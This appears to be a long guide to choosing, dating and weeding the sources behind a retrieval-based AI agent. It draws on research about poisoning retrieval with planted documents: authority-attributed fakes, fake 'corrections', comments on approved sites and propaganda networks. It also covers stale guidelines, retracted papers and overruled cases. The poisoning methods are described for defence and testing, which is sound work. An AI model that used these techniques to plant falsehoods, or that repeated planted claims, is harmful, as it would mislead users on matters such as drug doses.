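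The operator should repeat the count after any change to the model, the instructions, the search tool or the output format. Amani and colleagues gave several models the same 1,000 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 825 of them and GPT-5.3-chat for only 140. An operator who switched from the Claude model to the GPT model would have gone from 175 answers without a search to 860, with no change to the list. Instructions also affected the count. OpenAI's o4-mini searched the web for 634 of the prompts under its own instructions but for 478 under those written for GPT-5.3-chat. Vendors can change their search engines without telling anyone, so the count is worth running every month even if the operator has changed nothing.

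## Testing the list against planted documents

An agent that uses only the sources on its list can still repeat a falsehood planted on an approved site. Researchers have run many experiments on this kind of retrieval poisoning, but most begin with the false text already in the corpus. The operator also has to ask how the text could get there, because that is the stage that source approval can control.

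### Being retrieved and being believed

According to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a planted text succeeds only if the search ranks it high enough for the model to receive it and the model then adopts its claim. In the paper's example, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the planted text says that Apple's Tim Cook has been OpenAI's chief executive since 2024. The text contains no instructions to the model, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands won't detect it.

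The researchers added five planted texts per question to databases of millions of texts, and the models gave the planted answer about 90% of the time. On one set of questions the rate was 97%, with 2,681,468 genuine texts in the database. The size of the database gave little protection because the search ranks texts by how well they match the question, and the researchers had written the planted texts to match.

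These figures assume that the attacker can write to the corpus. Zou and colleagues mention three ways to do so: editing Wikipedia, publishing pages that a system collects from the internet, and working inside the company that owns the database. The risk to any one question is therefore a product of three probabilities:

P(planted) × P(retrieved, if planted) × P(believed, if retrieved).

The experiments measure the last two, while an allowlist mainly reduces the first. A 90% success rate in the experiments doesn't mean 90% of an agent's answers are at risk. A careful list also does little to protect the agent once an approved page contains false text.

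### What a single document can do

Five planted texts can fill every place in a search that returns five results, but *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that one planted text can be enough. Its method, AuthChain, writes a document that addresses every part of the question and attributes the false answer to a respected institution, with a recent date. Averaged over six models, AuthChain succeeded for 87.0%, 81.5% and 77.8% of questions on three question sets. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one text per question, averaged 60%, 45% and 56%.

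A selector also looks for authority and currency in a source. But a selector can check whether the institution published the document, while the model has only the text's claim that it did. Two defences that make the model weigh the retrieved documents more carefully reduced AuthChain's success rate to between 11% and 60%, depending on the model and the questions.

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) disguised the false answer as a recent correction to the accepted one. A single planted document succeeded for 61% to 91% of questions. However, the models were small, and two of the three corpora contained no more than 200 genuine passages. Success rates were lowest in the largest corpus, which had 9,139 genuine passages, but its questions were also different, so its size may not be the reason.

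Researchers disagree about how much the presentation of false information matters. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that a false passage relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Changing the passage's style altered the odds of an error by at most about a third. Irrelevant false passages usually did little harm.

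Success rates also depend on how researchers count successes. AuthChain counts any answer that contains the false claim, even one that mentions it only to reject it. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) scored the same answers in two ways. With one planted passage per question, 60 of 100 answers contained the false claim, but a second model judged that only 35 endorsed it and was unsure about another nine. AuthChain's rates are therefore probably too high, although an agent that endorsed a planted claim 35% of the time would still be unusable for questions about drug doses.

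Dahal and Xiong also tried telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. Endorsements rose from 35 to 61 on one question set and from 42 to 55 on another, so such a warning may do harm. A more elaborate defence, which filters passages and resolves conflicts between them, cut endorsements to 11 and 7. A detector based on retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 bad answers when there was one planted passage, but none when there were five.

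### How much the set-up matters

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 combinations of settings. They varied the question set, the retriever, the number of passages retrieved, how the system split documents, the model, and the number of databases and how many of them contained planted text. The table shows the five largest average effects on the attack's success rate.

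| Change | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b instead of Meta's Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 |
| Following links between related documents instead of matching keywords | −14.3 |
| Comparing embeddings instead of matching keywords | −7.3 |
| Planting text in the second database as well | +6.2 |
| Adding a second database | −4.4 |

Adding a clean database helped, but the choice of model or retriever could matter much more. The second database was a copy of the first without the planted text, so it supplied more correct passages but no independent evidence. If the attacker reached both databases, the two effects together caused a rise of 1.8 points over a single poisoned database.

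Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance of including a planted one by 9.2 percentage points. The gpt-oss model declined to answer less often than Llama, which probably explains part of its higher failure rate.

The study used only two models and 100 pairs of similar questions. Its planted passages began with the question and repeated its key terms, which gives them an advantage in a keyword search. A different attack might narrow the gap between retrievers, so operators have reason to test their own set-up rather than copy the best one in the table.

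### Planted claims on the live web

On the open web, anyone can meet the first requirement by publishing a page. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, put an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website that gets little traffic. It reported the results of an invented contest in South Dakota, according to an interview in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Einarsson and colleagues note that mainstream AI assistants were repeating the claim as fact within a day. The trick took about 20 minutes. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that the topic was easy to dominate because almost nobody searches for it.

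The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian propaganda sites linked to the Kremlin, relies on volume. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network had more than 190 websites when the French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, and it published over 3.6 million articles that year. Its apparent aim was to get propaganda into models' training data rather than to reach human readers. In NewsGuard's 2025 audit, chatbots repeated the network's claims in a third of responses.

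That result could mean that the number of articles overwhelms better sources, or that the articles get through mainly where better sources have published nothing. Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues supports the second explanation. According to NPR, Wack's working paper found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed but only 76% of the others, a failure rate more than three times as high.

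This doesn't prove that the fact-checks made the difference, because fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims that newspapers also cover. Both explanations could also be true, since a propagandist can look for subjects nobody else has written about. But if gaps are the larger problem, the operator needs good sources on the subjects where falsehoods circulate, as well as a way to block bad ones.

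### Chatbots against search engines

In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard published a test of how well AI tools resist such claims without an allowlist. For each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, they wrote a neutral question about whether the event had happened and a leading question that treated it as fact. One leading question was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", when Russia had shelled it. They put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

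The chatbots clearly debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), compared with 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%). Nearly a fifth of the chatbot answers were mixed. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links.

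The comparison is rough. A page of search results passed if even one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood, whether or not a reader would have clicked on it. With only 15 narratives, a few unusual ones could also account for much of the gap. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative. That is a fair point about the average user's risk, but good coverage of rare questions is likely to be thin.

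The results are encouraging about models' judgement, but source selection is still necessary. Claude's answers cited state-aligned media more often when they failed to debunk a narrative than when they succeeded. The test was also only in English. When NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for a false figure. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites in a network the French government had identified. A strict allowlist would have excluded both sources.

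### Comments on approved sites

An allowlist offers much less protection against text that the public can add to an approved site. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied this with 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Three open-source research agents retrieved 17% to 23% of their pages from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. They often retrieved the same pages for different questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube page for all 11 questions in a product comparison.

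An attacker therefore only needs to know which pages come up repeatedly for a topic, not exactly what users will ask. The researchers simulated a comment by adding about 13 words to the search engine's short extract from one popular page. The words recommended something invented, such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin. The researchers changed only what the agents received, so nobody else saw the false text.

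| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Of those, reports that named the invention | All reports that named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The altered page came up less reliably than AuthChain's document, which the search retrieved for 91% to 98% of questions. On the live web, getting a page retrieved is an obstacle for the attacker. When about 130 words were added to the end of each of three full Reddit threads, 30% to 53% of the reports that retrieved one of the threads still named the invention.

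All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, so current agents may resist planted text better. Commercial systems also differ in their exposure to it. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but 0.4% in OpenAI's (three citations in 176 reports). The researchers didn't attack either system because doing so would have required publishing false text on the real web.

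After an early draft of the study came out, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements recognised that they were targets and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack on 460 supplement questions, and 46 of the resulting reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

Blocking eight user-written sites stopped the attack. The quality score for one agent's reports fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but a language model gave those scores, and the researchers warn that they mainly reflect how well the agent writes. A reader who wanted to know how other customers had cancelled a contract might notice the loss of those sites more. Screening for odd language instead of blocking sites didn't work, because the planted text read more smoothly than the genuine comments.

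Approving only the edited section of a site, as with Vísir's newsroom, often helps, but comments printed beneath an article may still come in with the page. The operator should check the text the tool delivers, which can include things a person reading the page would skip. Wikipedia has no separate edited section to approve, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents.

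### Which routes an allowlist closes

The table assumes that the search tool enforces the list. A preference in the prompt closes none of these routes.

| How the false text gets in | Does the allowlist stop it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown site, such as Germain's page or the Pravda network | Yes | Good sources on the same subject |
| A lookalike of an approved site | Yes, if the list has the exact domain | A record of official domains |
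| Public comments, reviews or uploads on an approved site | No | Approving only edited sections, and removing comments from the text |
| An approved publisher or staff account that an attacker has taken over | No | A second, unrelated source |
| An insider who can add files to a stored corpus | No | A second person to approve each addition |
| An approved site that repeats a planted claim in good faith | No | Tracing the claim to its origin |

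An attacker can also take over a source by buying its expired domain, or wait until after approval to edit a page, so approved sources need rechecking.

Even sources that contain no false text can mislead an agent. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, added true documents that answered a slightly different question from the one the user had asked. Search agents' accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3. An accurate page about a child's dose could similarly lead the pharmacists' agent to give a wrong answer about an adult's. No selection criterion would exclude such a page, because another user will need it.

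### Forty sources or four hundred

Each approved source is one more place an attacker could break into. Suppose that every source has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of *n* sources fails is then

1 − 0.995ⁿ,

which comes to 18% for 40 sources and 87% for 400. The 0.5% is only an illustration. Real failures also come in clusters, because many sites run the same publishing software or belong to the same company. Clustering means fewer years with a failure, but more sources failing at once.

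The case for a short list is weaker than these figures suggest, because a short list has fewer independent documents to contradict a false one. If a compromised source covers a given question, and each other source has a 5% chance of covering it, then in a list of 40 there is a 14% chance that none of the other 39 does. In a list of 400, that chance is almost zero.

*One Shot Dominance* gives some idea of how much it helps to have correct documents that contradict a false one. The researchers mixed correct documents with false ones, using 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could already answer from memory. When half the documents were correct, a plainly written false document succeeded 32% of the time, averaged over three GPT models. When three-quarters were correct, it succeeded 9% of the time. Adding an invented endorsement from an authority raised those rates to 61% and 45%.

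The next table combines these rates with the yearly risk of a break-in, assuming that the attacker targets one particular question and that half of the documents the model receives are correct with the short list and three-quarters with the long one.

| | 40 sources | 400 sources |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source compromised in a year | 18% | 87% |
| Plain falsehood succeeds, if planted | 32% | 9% |
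| Both happen | 6% | 8% |
| Falsehood with an invented endorsement succeeds, if planted | 61% | 45% |
| Both happen | 11% | 39% |

The two lists are about equally safe against a clumsy attacker, because the longer list's extra evidence nearly makes up for its extra points of entry, but the short list is much safer against a skilful one. The rates come from old models and a small experiment that counted any mention of the false answer as a successful attack, so only the general pattern is reliable.

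*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) gives more reason to doubt that extra sources protect an agent. Shah and Ozgur built four imaginary worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They then placed one convincing false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though several true articles contradicted the false one and the agent could keep searching. Agents rarely searched more when sources disagreed, and they remained confident in their wrong answers.

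The experiment always ranked the false article first, whereas a real attacker would have to get it there. OpenAI has also released stronger models since GPT-5. Still, the experiment suggests that contradicting evidence helps only if the agent looks for and uses it.

An operator can keep a long list and still limit the damage by restricting each source to certain subjects. If only ten of the 400 sources may support an answer about doses, the yearly chance that at least one of them fails is about 5%. Without this restriction, an attacker who broke into a pharmacy news site could plant a false dose there, and the agent might use it in an answer.

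For the most dangerous questions, the agent could be set to answer only when two sources with different owners agree. An attacker would then have to compromise at least two of the ten sources in the same year. The probability of that is about 0.1% if the sources fail independently. The agent would decline more often, including when only one good source covers a drug. An attacker could also stop it from answering on a subject by making one source contradict the others, but for a drug dose, no answer is better than a wrong one.

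### Planting documents in your own system

The operator can test all this on a copy of the agent that only the test team should be able to use. A wrapper around the search tool can add false text to the results before they reach the model, as Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov did, so no public website has to be changed. The false claims should include a distinctive term, such as an invented drug name, so that software can find every answer that mentions it.

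Fifty questions are enough to start with. For each one, the operator should try the same false claim in three places, one at a time:

1. On an unlisted site. The search tool should never pass it to the model.
2. In a public comment on an approved site. If the operator has approved only edited text, this shouldn't reach the model either.
3. In the body of an approved document, as if an attacker had taken over the publisher. This will reach the model whenever the search ranks it high enough, so the test measures how often the agent endorses the claim, notices a conflict or declines to answer.

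For the first two, the wrapper must add the text before the filter or comment remover runs. Otherwise, the test bypasses the defence it is meant to check.

Each question also needs a run without planted text, to show how the agent normally answers. An operator considering a defence can follow Dahal and Xiong's method and run both versions with and without it. This gives four answers per question and shows whether the defence blocks some false answers but causes others. People should read the answers that mention the false claim, because software can't reliably tell whether an answer endorses the claim or warns against it.

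An agent with a perfect score on 50 questions could still have a true failure rate of up to about 6%. A team whose agent gives drug doses would want several hundred questions on dosing alone, and could rerun them along with the acceptance test.

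## Marking when each document stops applying

An approved document can mislead an agent without anyone having planted false information. A stale document is genuine and was right when written, but it no longer applies. One example is a treatment guideline whose advice has since been reversed. Unlike a page that its owner rewrites, a stale document can stay exactly as the selector approved it. Such documents are common. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed.

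### Why one date is not enough

Suppose a regulator publishes a notice on March 1 that lets pharmacists dispense 60 days' supply of a medicine instead of 30. The notice takes effect on June 1 and replaces one from 2019. The operator needs to record four things:

- the new notice's publication date, March 1
- its effective date, June 1
- the end of validity of the 2019 notice, also June 1
- the named successor of the 2019 notice, which is the new one

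On April 1, a pharmacist who follows the newest document and dispenses a 60-day supply breaks the rule still in force.

Advice can also be dropped without being replaced. The European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline suggested considering the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan. According to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), the 2025 edition dropped the recommendation after the drug's American approval for urothelial cancer was withdrawn. An operator who watched only for new editions would have learned of the withdrawal late.

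### What one outdated document does

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 recommendations that official sources had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. They first asked each model the questions without any documents and kept only those it answered correctly. Then they added one outdated document and asked again. Their measure is

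questions that the model now gets wrong ÷ questions it got right without retrieval.

On the medical questions that the models would otherwise have answered correctly, a neutrally worded outdated document led a small Llama model to err on 30% and a small Qwen model on 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

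GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers (89%). The paper doesn't explicitly state which wording GPT-5.5 received, but its appendix lists the instruction to follow the document as standard for these tests. The standard prompt also called the outdated text the "most current" documentation. The 89% was therefore probably measured under heavy pressure to follow the document, and a model that does so when instructed is partly doing its job. On law, software and platform policy, GPT-5.5 changed only 16 of 79 correct answers.

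The result is still a problem for operators who use an allowlist, because they often tell an agent to trust its approved sources over its own memory. They can't just drop that instruction, because retrieval is useful when the model defers to what it retrieves. When given the current document instead, six open models each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly, so operators have to control which documents the model defers to.

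### Stating when the advice ended

The study's most useful experiment used 50 reversals with a clear end date. Ahmed and colleagues showed each model the same old document twice, changing only the stated date of the question. The old advice still applied on the earlier date but not on the later one, so a model that used the dates properly would switch from the old answer to the new one.

With dates alone, the two large models in the test made only six or seven of the 50 switches. When a sentence or a small table stated when the evidence stopped applying, they made between 47 and 50. The poor result with dates alone is not very surprising, because a document's date shows how old it is but not whether anybody has changed the advice since.

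Small models made much less use of the stated end date and were also poor at judging whether a document was out of date. A small Llama model labelled all 87 outdated medical statements as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Someone other than the model therefore has to mark which documents are out of date.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) found a similar effect with 59 corrections to EU laws. When five models were shown the original and corrected passages without labels, they picked the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. When each passage was dated and labeled as the original or the correction, the four larger models picked the corrected version 99% to 100% of the time. Gracia acknowledges that the labels made the task easy, which is what an operator wants them to do.

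Plain dates can be enough if the model sees both the old and new versions. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested 468 facts that change, such as which team an athlete plays for. Given a list of old and new statements, newest first, one model answered 33% of the questions correctly. Adding the year to each statement raised this to 98%. With the years, the model could choose the latest statement, whereas Ahmed and colleagues' models had only the old document. An agent may also retrieve only the old version, so that version's label has to make sense by itself.

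### When ranking by date backfires

A simpler remedy is to rank newer documents higher. Ahmed and colleagues tried this with one current and two outdated documents per question, giving recency the same weight as similarity to the question. With correct dates, the share of correct answers that became wrong fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points but was still between 53% and 61%. Without dates, the gains nearly disappeared, and with incorrect dates, the ranking never selected the current document. Documents can easily get incorrect dates, for example when a website stamps an old page with the day it moved to a new server.

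Favouring recent documents can lower accuracy even when every date is right, because some questions are about the past. In *Chronofy*, Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) asked a model 897 questions about news. The model answered 45.0% correctly when articles were ranked by similarity, and 38.1% when the ranking favoured the newest articles. Accuracy rose to 48.8% when the researchers supplied the period each question concerned and the ranking favoured articles from that period. When software worked out the period from the question instead, it succeeded for only 38% of questions, and accuracy was 45.9%.

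Some kinds of information also go out of date faster than others. Syed and colleagues found that searches of hospital records worked best when older laboratory results were quickly given less weight and diagnoses kept their full weight regardless of age. A potassium result from six months ago is a poor guide to a patient's current level, but a diagnosis of a genetic condition still applies. An operator with little time should therefore start with documents about things that change often, such as prices, doses and legal limits.

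### What agents' memories show

Agents that store facts as they work and retrieve them later have the same problem with their own notes. A coding agent might record that a service runs on port 8000 and, after a change, record that it runs on port 8080. A question about the port would match both notes.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) tested this with four sets of changing software facts. With ordinary retrieval, a model that had to answer gave the old value in 15% to 40% of cases. Similarity scores couldn't solve this. On average, a contradiction was slightly more similar to the original note than a rewording was, because changing one number alters a sentence very little.

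Yadav's system, MemStrata, splits each fact into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "the service", "runs on port" and "8000". Each record has a `valid_from` date, a `valid_to` date and a `superseded_by` link. If a new fact has the same subject and relation but a different value, the system closes the old record, keeping it but leaving it out of ordinary searches. This cut the rate of outdated answers to 3% on one set and zero on the other three.

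Those tests favored the rule. Each set had only 20 to 30 pairs of simple sentences, and the new fact always arrived after the old one. If a librarian added a 2019 edition to a corpus that already held the 2024 edition, a rule based on order of arrival would wrongly retire the 2024 edition. Documents are also harder to split into facts than simple sentences. If the software recorded an adult dose and a child's dose under the same subject, one correct dose would replace the other.

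Recording the end date isn't enough if the search doesn't use it. Murshed examined Graphiti, a memory system that marks old facts as invalid. It marked 157 of 179 replaced facts, but its default search didn't use the marks. The top result was current for 35% of questions. Putting the valid facts first raised that to 83%, and the share of correct answers rose from 59% to 89%.

How the agent presents old versions may also matter. *Ground Truth First* (2026) found that a model answered 72 of 81 questions correctly when given replaced facts as separate dated records, and 79 when given the history in prose. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it is still a reason to leave old versions out of the context when the question doesn't need them.

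### Retracted papers and overruled cases

A journal retracts a paper by withdrawing it after publication. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 well-known retracted articles. The models described only 12% to 18% as retracted. The false alarm rate was about one in a thousand.

AI tools with web access can still miss retractions. In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, gave nine free AI tools five tasks for each of 15 retracted papers, including summarising the paper and explaining why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for eight papers. Three tools marketed specifically for research did not complete all five correctly for any paper. One of them, SciSpace,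 included the retracted paper without a warning in its overview of the topic for eight of the 15.

It is easy to find out whether a paper has been retracted. Gracia looked up 397 retracted papers in OpenAlex, a free index of research, and found 392 of them flagged as retracted. An operator can check every paper in the corpus against such an index or the Retraction Watch database, and put the result in that paper's record.

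*Dead Science Walking* (2026) suggests scoring an answer by counting the retracted papers it uses as support without a warning, dividing by the number of supporting citations, and subtracting the result from 1. Discussing a retraction as history doesn't lower the score. An answer with ten supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers, scores 0.8. Even at that score, one of the two might be the only source for a dose, so an operator in medicine should count any such citation as a failure.

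The record of a retracted paper should show no period in which an agent may use its findings. Unlike an old guideline, which was the right one to follow in its time, a paper with fabricated data was never reliable. Papers retracted for plagiarism or duplicate publication may have sound findings, but the operator can usually find another source for them.

Court decisions are harder to mark because the decision that ends a case's authority is a separate document, which may mention the case only briefly. Lawyers use citators, services such as Shepard's and KeyCite whose editors read new decisions and flag the older cases that those decisions weaken or overrule. American courts issue thousands of decisions a day, according to *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025), so publishers employ many lawyers for this work and charge high prices.

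The developers of a search tool for public defenders left out general case law because they lacked that status information. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) explains that about 7.8% of lower-court decisions are later reversed on appeal, and the tool had no reliable way to identify decisions that were no longer good law. It instead searches past briefs, internal documents and public directives, some of which contain alerts about overturned cases. The developers accepted narrower coverage, which they might have avoided by subscribing to a citator.

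A model can present an overruled rule as current law even when the overruling decision is in the corpus. In a 2024 test described in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, a commercial legal tool presented a rule from *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the very decision that had overruled it. A lawyer who checked only that the citation was real would have missed the error. Legal tools have changed since that test.

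### The record and the rule

The source record described earlier identifies the publisher. Each document whose advice can expire also needs a second, shorter record. The table shows this second record for two guidelines from NICE, the body that writes treatment guidelines for England. Both cover ME/CFS, a long-term illness in which exertion can make symptoms much worse.

| Field | Old guideline | New guideline |
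|---|---|---|
| Document | CG53 | NG206 |
| Published | August 22, 2007 | October 29, 2021 |
| Applies from | August 22, 2007 | October 29, 2021 |
| Stops applying | October 29, 2021 | No end date announced |
| Status | Replaced | In force at the last check |
| Replaces | None recorded | CG53 |
| Replaced by | NG206 | None |
| Extent of the replacement | Whole document | Not applicable |
| Evidence | NG206 names CG53 as the guideline it replaces | NICE's page for NG206 |
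| Checked | Date and name | Date and name |

The "extent" field is there because a new document often replaces only one chapter of an old one, and a court may overrule a case on one point while leaving the rest in force. Status needs its own field because an empty end date could mean that the document still applies or that nobody checked.

If *t* is the date the question is about, a document can support an answer about what applied then only if

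applies from ≤ *t* < stops applying.

For most questions, *t* is today. If a user mentions a past event without giving its date, the agent should ask for the date before answering. The next table gives a rule for newer, older and undated documents.

| What the selector finds | What to record | What the agent may use |
|---|---|---|
| A newer document names the older one as replaced, and has the same publisher | End date and successor for the older one | Each document for its own period |
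| A newer document from the same publisher doesn't mention the older one | Status "unclear" for the older one, until a person compares them | The newer one, with a note that the older may still apply |
| A newer document from another publisher disagrees | No end date for either | Both, as a disagreement |
| A newer document takes effect later | Its effective date | The older one until then |
| An older edition arrives after the newer one | Its own period and its successor | The older edition for its own period only |
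| A document has no date | Status "unknown" | Background that doesn't change, but never current advice |
| The publisher withdraws a document without replacing it | End date, and "no successor" | The document for its own period only |
| A journal retracts a paper | No period of use | The paper as history, with a warning |

Software can use the dates to filter documents before the search, which protects against errors by small models that don't handle labels well. It should also attach a plain sentence to every chunk about when the document applies, since the model may receive a passage without the title page. For the old guideline, the sentence could be: "This guideline applied until October 29, 2021, when NG206 replaced it."

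### One guideline, three questions

CG53 recommended offering graded exercise therapy, a programme of fixed increases in activity, to people with mild or moderate ME/CFS. NG206 reversed this and tells doctors not to offer such programmes. It also no longer presents cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy, as a primary treatment.

Suppose a doctor asks whether to offer a patient graded exercise therapy today. The filter removes CG53, and the agent answers no, based on NG206. If the corpus also includes the ME/CFS report by IQWiG, a German institute that assesses treatments, the agent may find a conflict over the talking therapy. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) notes that IQWiG judged the same trial differently and reported a short-term benefit from the therapy. IQWiG's report can't replace a NICE guideline, so the agent should report both views and who holds them.

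Suppose a patient asks whether a docter who recommended graded exercise in 2015 was following NICE's guidance. CG53 still applied then, so the correct answer is yes. If the operator had deleted CG53 when NG206 came out, the agent would find only a guideline against offering the therapy, and could wrongly accuse the doctor of ignoring the guidance. The agent should add that NICE has since reversed the recommendation, so that the patient doesn't mistake the answer for current advice.

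If an outdated document is deleted, the model's memory is a poor substitute for it. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 questions built from successive versions of medical guidelines. The models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on the old recommendations as on the current ones. Adding search tools changed the results by −3 to +14 percentage points.

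A real Thai court case shows the same mistake. A woman died, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. In 2014 the Supreme Court refused because the law didn't list siblings among the heirs. An amendment in 2015 added them, and a model that read the current text wrongly answered that the sister should be paid. Across 13 models, reading the current text lowered scores by 0.45 points out of 10 when an amendment had changed the rule, and not at all when it had changed only the wording. Where the law had been repealed and the current text contained nothing to cite, scores fell by 0.79. These average drops are modest, but a wrong answer about an inheritance can cost someone a lot of money.

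A third user might ask when NICE changed its advice. To answer, the agent needs both guidelines in its context, each with its label. Chen argues that a corpus for a disputed disease must keep replaced guidelines for this reason, although the ten sources in Chen's own system include NG206 but not CG53.

NICE published a draft of the new guideline in November 2020, almost a year before the final version. For a question about treatment in December 2020, a search that favours the newest document would select the draft, even though CG53 was still in force. Recording the dates when each guideline applied also prevents this error.

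The operator can turn these questions into a test. For each replaced document, the test team asks the same question twice, once with a date before the change and once with a date after it, and checks that the answer switches from the old advice to the new. The team should then repeat the test with the current version hidden from the search. In that case the agent may decline to answer for the later date, but it shouldn't present the old advice as current.

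## Removing sources and answering objections

Marking a document as outdated limits the harm it can do, but some sources are no longer useful, and others should never have been added. Many American libraries remove such items using CREW (Continuous Review, Evaluation and Weeding), a method the Texas State Library and Archives Commission developed in 1976 for small libraries.

The state library has withdrawn its CREW manual. *A Gold Standard Tool for Library Weeding Was Quietly Shut Down* (Jensen, 2025) dates the removal using saved copies of the library's website. The manual was still there in December 2024, but by late February 2025 a notice had replaced it, stating that the library had archived the manual and did not plan to update it. The library gave no reason. Others still use the method, and South Dakota State Library's *Public Librarian’s Guide to Weeding* (2026) recommends its basic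 approach.

### How to read a CREW formula

*CREW* (Larson, 2012) gives each subject a formula with three parts: the years since the book's latest copyright date, the years since anyone last used it, and the MUSTIE faults (misleading, ugly, superseded, trivial, irrelevant, available elsewhere). An X means a test doesn't apply. The table also draws on Shortgrass Library System's *CREW Guidelines for Weeding*, a short chart of the formulas.

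| Subject | Formula | When to consider removing a book |
|---|---|---|
| Library science | 10/3/MUSTIE | It is over ten years old, nobody has used it for three years, or it has a MUSTIE fault |
| Computing | 3/X/MUSTIE | It is over three years old or has a MUSTIE fault, however often people borrow it |
| Medicine | 5/3/MUSTIE | It is over five years old, nobody has used it for three years, or it has a MUSTIE fault |
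| Local history | X/X/X | None of the tests applies |

Even within a subject there are exceptions. Larson would keep a manual for the previous release of a program, because some people haven't updated, and a book on a programming language for up to ten years if people still use the language.

A book that fails even one test comes up for review, and a person then decides whether to remove it. Larson estimates that about 80% of the books nobody has borrowed for three years can be removed, so a rule that removed them all automatically would be wrong about one in five. The South Dakota State Library likewise calls the age thresholds "review points, not automatic discard dates".

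Larson also says that volunteers can pull worn books and surplus copies off the shelves, but staff who take no part in selecting books shouldn't make the final decision to remove one. Similarly, software can list candidates for removal from an agent's corpus each month, and the person who admits sources on a subject can decide which to remove.

### Retrieval logs in place of loans

An operator can apply the age test almost unchanged to documents with no recorded end date. The test of use needs more care. A loan shows that a reader chose the book, but a search tool retrieves passages that resemble the question, so a page written to mislead the agent could have an excellent record of use. The log should therefore also show how often the agent cited each source and how often a person objected to the result.

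Low use can mislead too. Suppose that pharmacists need a certain safety notice once every five years on average, at random times. The chance that nobody needs it in a given three-year period is

e^(−3/5) ≈ 55%.

CREW's three-year test would flag a safety notice more often than not, even though the notice might be the most important document in the corpus on the day someone needs it. An operator should exempt safety notices from this test, much as CREW exempts local history.

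Sometimes people don't use a book because they can't find it. Larson suggests checking whether a good but neglected book has the wrong subject headings. The equivalent for an agent is to ask a question that an unused document answers and see whether the search returns that document. If it doesn't, the search needs repair and the document should stay.

The MUSTIE faults also change their meaning a little.

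| Fault | In an agent's corpus | Where the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | The source makes a false or dangerous statement | A page that quotes a false claim to refute it can look bad in a single passage |
| Ugly | Software has garbled the text, for example by losing a decimal point | The original may be excellent |
| Superseded | A newer version has replaced it | Users may ask what applied in the past |
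| Trivial | It contains little that anyone would need to know | A two-line notice can contain a vital warning |
| Irrelevant | It falls outside the written scope | The scope may be too narrow for what users ask |
| Elsewhere | Another approved source has the same content | Two sources that did their work separately can expose each other's errors |

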